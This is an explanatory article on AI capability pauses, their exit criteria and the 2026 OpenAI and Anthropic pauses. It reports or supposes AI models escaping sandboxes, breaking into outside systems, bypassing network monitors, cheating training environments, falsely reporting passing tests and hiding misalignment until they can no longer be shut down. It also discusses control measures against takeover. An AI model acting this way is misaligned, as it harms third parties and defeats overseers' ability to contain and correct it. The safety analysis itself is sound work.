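# When to End a Hold on Frontier AI Capability, and How Long It Should Last

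## What is a hold on frontier AI capability, and how can it end?

A hold on frontier AI capability is a deliberate stop to making the most advanced AI systems more capable. During a hold, existing systems stay in use and safety research continues. A company can impose a hold on itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for parts of their training in 2026. A government can impose one on the companies in its territory, and several states can agree on one. In public debate, people mostly call a hold a "pause", if they expect it to end, or a "moratorium", which suggests that it lasts until somebody lifts it.

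Advocates want a hold because they think developers are scaling AI faster than researchers are learning to align it. Scaling means making AI systems more capable through more training compute (the processing power used to train a model), better algorithms or more data. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. A coding agent that deletes the failing tests and then reports that every test passes is misaligned, but a chatbot that gives a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge is not.

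Advocates most fear loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody meant to give them and people can no longer correct the systems or switch them off. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sets out the case for slowing down in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He argues that safety work takes time at each stage of development, and that if developers lack that time before they build the next generation, they fail, and humanity may not survive. He calls slowing down for this reason "capability restraint", a term that also covers partial slowdowns and a single company dropping out of the race.

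### What stops and what continues

A hold has to cover three routes to higher capability: larger training runs, further reinforcement learning and new algorithms. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This method has driven much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics, so capping only the size of the initial training run would miss a good deal of progress. New algorithms are the hardest route to close. Frontier training depends on large data centres and on chips from a handful of suppliers, which inspectors can find and count. Algorithm research needs far less visible equipment, and Carlsmith doubts that one state could verify that a rival had stopped it. He adds that the surveillance needed for high confidence would be frightening in itself.

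The world keeps changing during a hold, if only because people keep using existing models. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) notes that even if AI progress slowed sharply, firms could still gain capability by finding new ways to integrate the systems they have. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, argues in an interview that AI frozen at today's level would still transform society over 20 years on the scale of the internet (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

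Safety experiments continue too, and some of them involve training. Researchers retrain models to test a safeguard, or build deliberately flawed models to see whether an audit catches the flaws. AI systems could do much of this work, so Carlsmith wants any hold to set aside computing power and model access for automated alignment research. Safety work is hard to separate from capability work in practice, because a method that makes a model easier to direct may also make it more useful. People who worry enough about this would also stop alignment work on current systems. Carlsmith thinks that goes too far in most cases, though he concedes that a blunt global stop could be worthwhile if the danger were extreme and subtler measures proved unworkable.

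### Why hold at a middle level

A hold that begins very early leaves the alignment work almost entirely to people, who are few and slow. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone. If a hold begins very late, AI systems may already be able to overpower the institutions meant to restrain them. Many proposals therefore aim for a middle level of capability, at which AI systems can speed up alignment research considerably but cannot defeat human control.

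The fullest argument for such a level comes from an earlier essay in the same series, where Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the other, safe access to capable AI improves people's ability to handle the next systems. If the first loop accelerates while the speed of human researchers still limits safety work, safety falls behind. As an intermediate target, he proposes an AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Building one may well be much easier than building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field), and it cannot be harder, because anyone able to build the superintelligence could also build the lesser system.

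Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of expert alignment research. If so, AI will be able to do this research no later than it can take over, and the middle level probably exists. There would then be a period when somebody has the useful system but not yet the uncontrollable one. This argument doesn't establish how long that period would last. It could be short if AI accelerates its own development, and a hold is a way to lengthen it.

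Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* arrives at a similar level by considering handoff, the point at which humans let AI systems direct alignment research without checking each result. It recommends handing over only to systems slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research, implementation and strategy, because human control stops being feasible once systems are capable enough. A hold at the middle level does not require handoff, however. People can keep reviewing the work as the systems produce it and step in when something looks wrong.

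The strategy depends on the AIs that do the research being honest, or at least on people being able to get honest work out of them. An AI secretly pursuing its own goals could sabotage the research or hold back its best work. Carlsmith reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, would instead use the time to raise human intelligence, then leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. He expects any version of that plan that enhances biological brains to take more than a decade, so it would require a far more durable hold.

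### AI capability in late 2026

By November 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial share of the research at one leading developer, under human direction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express). In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with the overall pace only doubling. In September the company had itself estimated that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads'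 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Outsiders cannot fully check METR's findings because Anthropic redacted much of the report, a drawback that its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). METR's newest evaluations of public models appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from usage data at OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real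 research than the benchmarks imply.

It is therefore uncertain whether these systems have reached the middle level. They clearly speed up work whose results a program can check. But the public models failed at designing an evaluation, which is itself safety research, and this suggests that they are not yet expert alignment researchers in Carlsmith's sense. Anthropic's unreleased models may be closer. The hacking incidents that autonomous AI agents caused in 2026 are a reason not to assume that the upper boundary is far away.

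### Four ways a hold can end

**A date arrives.** A law or treaty can contain a sunset clause, under which it expires on a fixed day unless somebody renews it. Carlsmith mentions such clauses as a protection against institutions that entrench themselves. An expiry date prevents anyone from prolonging the hold simply by doing nothing, but it also ends the hold regardless of the state of alignment research. Developers can prepare their next training runs while they wait, then resume the race where it stopped.

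**A criterion is met.** An exit criterion is a condition, stated in advance, that allows scaling to resume once it is met. It might require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system or training run is acceptably safe in a given setting. Carlsmith would apply new criteria at each new level of capability because he does not expect one period of research to settle the problem for good. Whoever writes a criterion must do so before knowing what the decisive evidence will look like, and may therefore choose a test that a dangerous system can pass or one that no system could ever pass.

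**An authority decides.** A regulator, a head of government or a company's board can judge each case on its merits. In the domestic version that Carlsmith favours, a company submits its safety case to a government body that has no AI project of its own. Such a body can respond to unforeseen events, such as an illicit project catching up, which might justify accepting more risk from the approved projects. The arrangement is harder to sustain between rival states, because the reviewers would need to see a country's most valuable algorithms, and that country would expect its rivals to have them soon afterwards.

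**The hold collapses.** Here nobody concludes that scaling has become safe. A new government withdraws from the agreement, or a covert project overtakes the participants and they abandon restraint in response. Carlsmith gives a sense of the timescale using a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every 8 months. Suppose that the compliant leader stands still while a covert project has a fraction *f* of the leader's compute and keeps improving its algorithms at the old rate. It draws level after

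*t* = 8 × log₂(1/*f*) months.

A project with a tenth of the compute would be roughly 27 months behind, and one with a hundredth about four and a half years. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the compute could be anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years behind. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a hold, since fewer people would work on it with less compute for experiments, although automated research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could keep an international hold effective for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades.

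These endings combine in practice. When a sunset clause can be renewed, whoever holds the option to renew decides whether the hold ends. Somebody also has to judge whether the evidence meets a criterion for ending the hold.

### Premature release and indefinite freeze

Premature release means resuming scaling before developers can make the next systems safe. In a hypothetical case, a hold begins when AI systems match expert researchers and lasts eighteen months. The systems help write the safety case for their successor, which passes every test and receives the regulator's approval. But the successor has acquired goals of its own and recognised that it was being tested. It behaves impeccably for two years while companies and ministries connect it to their networks, then misbehaves once nobody can shut it down. Kokotajlo describes the same mechanism to Rodriguez and Cox, saying that a misaligned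 system that understands its situation may conceal its misalignment until it no longer needs to. Trial and error fails here because the error shows only when it is too late to correct.

An indefinite freeze is a hold that never ends, even though ending it would be better than continuing. Suppose a treaty permits scaling to resume only on formal proof that the next systems are safe. Six years of research cut the chance that those systems would cause a catastrophe from 20% to 2% (both figures are made up), and then progress stalls. Nobody can produce the proof, so the hold lasts another forty years. During that time the world still faces background risk, the yearly chance of death or civilisational catastrophe from causes other than the AI system being delayed. Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year for existential catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. Over forty years that accumulates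 to about 3.9%, nearly twice the risk that the treaty's members declined to run. About 60 million people also die each year, some from causes that safe and far more capable AI might have prevented. The comparison assumes that such AI would remove most of these dangers, which is open to doubt because the years after its arrival could bring dangers of their own.

A very long hold is not necessarily a freeze in this sense. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, but the stop can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Continuing could well be right in that situation.

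A government that has waited too long can still lift the hold, although it cannot recover what was lost during the delay, whereas a loss of control from resuming too early may be irreversible. This is a reason to lean towards caution, but not to set the standard for resuming as high as possible. Carlsmith suspects that states are less likely to adopt a hold that offers no serious route to approval, and those that do adopt one have less reason to stay in it. A standard that nobody can meet may therefore cause the hold to collapse, with scaling resuming before anyone has made the next systems safe.

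## What conditions for resuming have been proposed?

Since 2023, advocates of a hold have proposed four kinds of condition for ending one. Those that an outsider could check most easily are the least informative about safety. The simplest condition is a date. A measured threshold lets developers resume once their systems or safeguards pass a test set in advance. A consensus condition makes them wait until enough scientists, or enough of the public, agree that it is safe to resume. A marginal comparison ends the hold when another year of waiting would do more harm than good.

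### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading developer paused. The letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

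It is easy to verify that six months have passed, but that doesn't show whether alignment has improved. The words "at least" also leave the end date open, and the letter didn't specify whether training could resume if the protocols were unfinished, or who would decide. Elsewhere it said that developers should build powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. That condition is much more demanding than a date and could justify a hold of any length. The starting point was also unclear, because "more powerful than GPT-4" has no unit of measurement and OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train the model.

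### Safety thresholds

*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes basing pauses on tests instead of a date. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. The developers then analyse the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. The paper describes four ways to organise this: public pressure on developers who take part voluntarily, an agreement among developers, a single auditor shared by several developers, or a legal duty.

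Stopping and resuming require different tests. If a model fails because it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the developer can add filters and tighten security, but the underlying model still has the knowledge and would fail again. Permission to resume therefore has to depend on a test of the safeguards, which is harder to design because it must anticipate how people might get around them. An outsider could tell whether a developer had met the threshold only if someone had chosen the test, the pass mark and the tester beforehand.

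In 2023, several people argued for conditional pauses, in which developers keep scaling until a model reaches a named level of danger, then stop until their protections catch up. Companies began to write such commitments into what they called responsible scaling policies. Unlike the open letter, this approach doesn't require developers to pause while their models are harmless, and it specifies what they must do before resuming. It also depends on evaluators noticing the danger in time, because the pause won't begin if their tests miss it.

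### Consensus and justified confidence

FLI's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is shorter and stricter than its first letter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do the work safely and keep the result under control, and strong buy-in from the public. Five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement rules out lifting the ban before both conditions are met but does not require lifting it afterward.

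The statement gives no way to measure either condition. A survey could measure how many researchers think superintelligence would be safe, but the statement doesn't specify which researchers count or how large a majority would be broad. Public buy-in might mean an opinion poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum, in one country or in all of them. Two governments could read the same survey and disagree about whether the ban should end. The statement also applies only to superintelligence, so developers could keep scaling up to whatever limit a regulator set below it.

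Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, want a global halt to frontier development until there is justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophe. Since a large majority can be confident for bad reasons, somebody would have to judge the reasons as well as count opinions.

MIRI researchers have also drafted an international agreement to implement a halt. Carlsmith describes it as a treaty aimed purely at stopping further progress, for a world in which the United States and China both join willingly. Its parties would cap training compute, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors could count a rival's chips and estimate its training runs, so the parties would have a fairly good idea of whether somebody had broken the agreement, but they would have no comparable way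 to tell when it was time to end it. Some advocates deliberately leave open when to end a halt and expect to decide after the immediate danger has passed.

### Plan A: a pause at the level of top experts

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives the most detailed timetable. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the proposal as slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the delay. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that something like the scenario happens at 5 to 20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary and partial transcript of Kokotajlo's interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

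*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi, recounts a scenario in which AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election and the new administration chooses a strategy in 2029. The United States and China declare their computing infrastructure, and the world stops all new training runs while negotiators work out the rules. The two countries also need equipment that lets each see what the other's data centres are doing, which would take one or two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed some text to the scenario. This first stop ends when the two sides have agreed on rules and can check that both are following them, and doesn't depend on any result in alignment research.

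Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise together and at the same rate from the early 2030s. Companies publish their training methods so that each country can object if the other is doing something dangerous. Most of the improvement comes from adding compute, because the parties try to hold back better algorithms. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes software progress as paused from about 2030, while total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

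In the mid-2030s the capability ceiling stops rising at "top-expert-dominating AI", systems that match or beat the best human experts at almost every task. These systems are also cheaper and faster than people, and their population doubles once or twice a year. Developers stay at this level until they finish their work on alignment, which the authors guess will be around 2040. Alexander writes of spending about ten years at this level, although a pause from the mid-2030s to 2040 would last only about five.

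The pause comes at this level because the authors think that people can still contain AIs of this kind without fully trusting them. Data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out over the network would take decades, and guards search everyone who enters or leaves for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Testers keep attacking these defences, sometimes with AIs that imitate a misaligned system. Alexander acknowledges that none of this would contain a superintelligence, so the developers have to solve alignment before they go further.

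**The stages of alignment work.** Developers first build these controls. They then use interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), better data and redesigned training to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not yet guaranteed to be so in every situation. Next they put vast numbers of those AIs to work on alignment. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed would solve the problem in a few years. Finally, these AIs develop systems whose safety people can understand much more reliably or even prove.

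Moving to AI researchers is the delicate step, because developers need the AIs' help before they know that the AIs are fully aligned. Alexander proposes using the early research to make the AIs trustworthy enough to do good alignment work instead of faking it. Developers would put tens of billions of researcher-years into the wider problem only after that. If the early work failed and nobody noticed, all the later work would rely on AIs that weren't trustworthy enough to do it.

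**The decision to resume.** Two decisions end the hold. When people are "very certain" that the expert-level AIs are aligned, they give those AIs control over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, such as the power to launch nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make policy. Building superintelligence requires a second decision and stronger assurance, since a method that works on expert-level systems may fail on far more capable ones. In the scenario, the second decision follows soon after the first, but Alexander says this is only for the flow of the story. If the AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that time.

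"Very certain" specifies neither a probability nor a test, so an outsider could not tell when developers had reached it. The scenario's more concrete milestones include reliable lie detectors for AIs in 2037 and a standard procedure for training honesty by 2038. Independent laboratories could check results like these by building AIs with known secrets and counting how often a detector finds those secrets. But even a perfect lie detector would pass an AI that sincerely but wrongly believed it was aligned.

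If alignment stays unsolved, Plan A's pause can continue indefinitely, so 2040, the year in its title, is a forecast and not a deadline. But the authors reject a near-complete shutdown of unspecified length, which they call Plan S, mainly because they expect such a treaty to collapse within a decade or so. A Plan A pause that ran well beyond 2040 would come under similar strain. For this reason, Alexander wants the parties to get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two. Plan A therefore allows an indefinite pause, but the authors' own argument gives little reason to rely on one. Kokotajlo also leaves the choice between the plans open, saying in the discussion below the announcement that Plan S might even be better.

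Soares doubts that people would act on an unwelcome result. In comments that Zvi quotes, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. In his view, the honest finding would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, but people would push ahead anyway. He hopes the attempt would produce enough evidence to make world leaders switch to Plan S. Such unwillingness would be a serious problem for any exit criterion, because a test protects people only if those in charge are prepared to fail a system they have spent years waiting for.

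### Approval at every step

Carlsmith wants new criteria at each level of capability, as in a responsible scaling policy, instead of one long pause. A developer makes the case for the next stage, and approval covers only that stage, so nobody has to show that alignment is solved for every future system. Within a country, he would want safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and he would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the developer met clear standards.

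The standards can loosen if illicit projects are catching up, and more generally Carlsmith wants decisions to pause or resume to follow the marginal costs and benefits of delay. On a simple version of this rule, the hold should continue for another year as long as

*r*₀ − *r*₁ > *b*,

where *r*₀ is the chance of an AI catastrophe if scaling resumes now, *r*₁ is the chance if it resumes a year later, and *b* is the background risk during that year. With Carlsmith's background risk of 0.1% for civilisation, or 0.75% for the average person's chance of dying, another year is worthwhile if research lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that this would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

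Anyone can see whether a regulator has approved a step, but it is much harder to tell whether the regulator was right, because no instrument measures *r*₀ or *r*₁. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by tens of percentage points, while a difference of less than one point can change what the rule recommends. The rule also depends on how fast the risk is falling, not on how large it is. If research stalled with a 20% chance of catastrophe remaining, the rule could recommend going ahead because waiting no longer helped. Carlsmith accepts that the trade-offs can weigh against restraint while a significant risk of misalignment remains. Before concluding that they do, a regulator would want to know whether researchers had run out of ideas or had only had a bad year.

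The table lists what each proposal requires. Plan A doesn't fit neatly into one kind, because its main pause starts at a capability threshold but ends based on people's confidence.

| Proposal | Kind | Condition for resuming | Stated length | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI open letter, 2023 | Date | Six months pass, while experts write safety protocols | At least six months | None named |
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | Measured threshold | Developers reach certain safety thresholds | Until they do | Developers, a shared auditor or a regulator |
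| Conditional pauses, 2023 | Measured threshold | Protections catch up with the danger that triggered the pause | Until they do | Usually the developer, under its own policy |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Consensus | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | None | None named |
| MIRI researchers' halt and draft agreement | Consensus | Justified confidence that development can continue without catastrophe | None | The participating states |
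| AI Futures Project, Plan A, 2026 | Threshold to pause, confidence to resume | People are very certain that expert-level AIs are aligned, with more assurance before superintelligence | Mid-2030s to about 2040, longer if necessary | National regulators under a US–China agreement |
| Carlsmith, 2026 | Marginal costs and benefits | A safety case for the next level only | None | A neutral third party |

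### Could anyone meet a standard of consensus or proof?

Critics of the strictest conditions argue that nobody may ever be able to meet them, however safe the technology becomes. Carlsmith objects to demands for formal proof or near-total agreement because background risk continues in the meantime. Present disagreements suggest that consensus would form slowly. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted by Zvi, describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful and people like himself who don't, with each side baffled by the other's intuition. Sceptics like Lee would readily agree that development is safe, so consensus would depend on persuading the most worried people. If "broad" consensus means that nearly everyone agrees, a small group of pessimists could keep the hold in place permanently.

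Requiring formal proof raises a different difficulty, because mathematicians can prove that a program meets a precise specification, but nobody has a precise specification of what people intend. Present AI systems are also enormous collections of numbers adjusted by training, and researchers understand only part of how they work. In Astral Codex Ten's best case for Plan A, researchers replace today's systems with more mathematical ones whose alignment they can prove. It is reasonable to hope that a large research effort would achieve this, but making it a condition for resuming would prolong the hold even if researchers had found strong evidence of safety that fell short of proof.

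Defenders of strict conditions reply that a lower standard would risk everyone's lives, including those of people who never agreed to the risk. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the about 60 million deaths each year from all causes. Counting only present-day lives, it would be worth waiting a year to remove one percentage point of risk, even if safe superintelligence would have prevented all of that year's deaths. Giving weight to future generations strengthens the case for waiting. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt his own Plan A, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

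This reply is convincing as long as waiting continues to reduce the risk. It doesn't show that the standard should be proof or unanimity, because those conditions can keep a hold in place after further research has stopped helping. A condition is too strict if a safe system would fail it, not merely because nobody has met it. If Soares is right about present methods, developers should fail, and a regulator would be right to turn them down for thirty years. Whoever proposes a condition could check in advance whether it is too strict by describing a safe system, listing the evidence its developers could realistically produce, and asking whether that evidence would be enough.

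## What did AI companies require before they resumed work in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work several times and had to decide when to resume, so their pauses are small tests of exit criteria. Before resuming, they mostly required stronger containment (barriers that keep an AI system away from the internet and other people's computers) and closer monitoring of what the system does inside those barriers. They relied less on evidence of better alignment. Each company judged for itself whether it had done enough. The completed pauses whose length the companies disclosed lasted weeks, and other work continued during the pauses, so none was a full hold.

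### Replaying old failures at OpenAI

In one of its pauses, OpenAI suspended limited employee use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had repeatedly found ways around restrictions on what it could access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026). Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of single actions and can interrupt them.

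OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It did not say how many replays it ran or what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught. The cases it rated low severity included the model trying, without good reason, to log in to other employees' machines. An outside reviewer might have rated these cases as more severe.

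This kind of replay shows whether new safeguards would have stopped old failures. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it restored only limited access and continued monitoring. After several weeks, it had seen no serious circumvention.

### The August pause and the restart of August 28

During a security test in July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Early evidence also suggested that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gave both as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

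OpenAI cleared its research workloads one at a time, moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Each workload that ran untrusted code needed a stronger sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The company designed its network controls so that breaking through one barrier would not be enough to reach the internet. Automated monitors had to cover all reinforcement learning and tool-use testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. After the most serious kind of alert, staff were to pause the activity if they could not determine within 30 minutes whether the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covered.

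OpenAI's stated condition for restarting its largest run changed between August and September. On August 18, the company said it was holding the run while it checked its safeguards and established "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave as the reason that new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place.

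OpenAI did publish some evidence of alignment in the same post. Its test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in and included tempting opportunities to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But the restarted run was training a future version of Astra, and OpenAI did not present these results as the reason for the restart. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the company met its alignment condition, relaxed it or dropped it.

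### What Anthropic fixed and what it was still investigating

Anthropic's pauses followed incidents in which Claude models being tested without their usual safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories, after OpenAI, to reveal a temporary pause in training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic said it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and for several weeks suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks together with the software that scores the model's attempts).

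Anthropic resumed internal evaluations after moving the riskiest ones to stronger sandboxes and adding a classifier that detects and blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. For outside evaluations to resume, testers had to adopt practices such as cutting off internet access by default and having the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses under close supervision before the real test. Most training restarted with a similar classifier. Some training environments stayed closed until a person could review them, and others until a better classifier was ready.

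When Anthropic restarted this work, it had not finished investigating why its models had behaved as they did. Its preliminary explanation was that the models' reasoning had led them to treat real systems as simulated, and that they would cause harm to complete a narrow task. New barriers can contain such a model without changing either tendency.

An earlier pause at Anthropic dealt more directly with a cause of misalignment. In April the company froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month because models were learning to cheat in them faster than staff could find the flaws. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and required each repaired one to pass a new review before returning to training. To study the flaws' effects, researchers later trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked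 other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

The experiment gives a good reason to require companies to repair flawed environments before training, but it doesn't show that repairs are enough. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings and that other flawed environments had gone undetected.

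Anthropic also set what it called "strict exit criteria" that spring. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet its criteria before returning to product work. Most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria, and it later acknowledged that the security drive had overlooked evaluations, where the incidents occurred. No criterion covered evaluations, so teams could meet all of theirs without fixing the problems there.

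### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's new network controls failed 23 days after it restarted its largest run. On September 20 an agent in a training run found a gap in the controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models.

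This time it stated its exit criterion during the pause. It would resume work after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own defences to find weaknesses, though it would never resume training the model involved.

Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the research environments. Some escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws and faulty settings. OpenAI fixed what the agents found and resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said the exercise had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out harder routes, or routes that the monitors would detect.

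The first condition was good because engineers can test whether a particular gap is closed. The second required OpenAI to carry out red-teaming but didn't define a passing result. A stricter version might have required a fresh team of agents to fail for a fixed number of days after the last repair. OpenAI may have done something similar, but its condition didn't require it.

### Two delays with no fixed end

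In late September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its leading model, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed the model among those being held back, because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. The hold delays a release and doesn't prevent OpenAI from training other models, but it shows that the company was willing to keep a finished product off the market for at least seven weeks.

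On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's latest delay, which put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. The delay did not follow an incident. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

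UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the training delay runs from November to January, and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has also suspended the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using any new one to help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

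The table sets out the conditions. In every case the company that had paused also decided whether it had met them.

| Work stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Not given | New safeguards catch all but minor misbehaviour in replays |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments, April | About a month | Each repaired environment passes a new review |
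| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements; in August also "more evidence of alignment" |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity evaluations | Over by August 31 | Testers adopt new containment and monitoring practices |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | New classifier, with human review for some |
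| OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Gap closed and more red-teaming done |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Since late September | The company's safety standards |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | The company is satisfied with its progress |

Most of these pauses could be short because the conditions for resuming work were engineering tasks. A team can close a network gap in days and check that same week whether an attacker can still get through. It takes longer to find out why a model attacked a real system and whether its successor would do the same, and the answer may not be clear. Anthropic conceded in September that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. The 2026 pauses are therefore a poor guide to how long a hold would last if ending it depended on alignment.

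### The written rules on stopping and restarting

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

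The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, the only effect may be that less careful ones overtake it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* replaces the old commitment with public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. These goals are weaker than conditions because missing one doesn't oblige anyone to stop.

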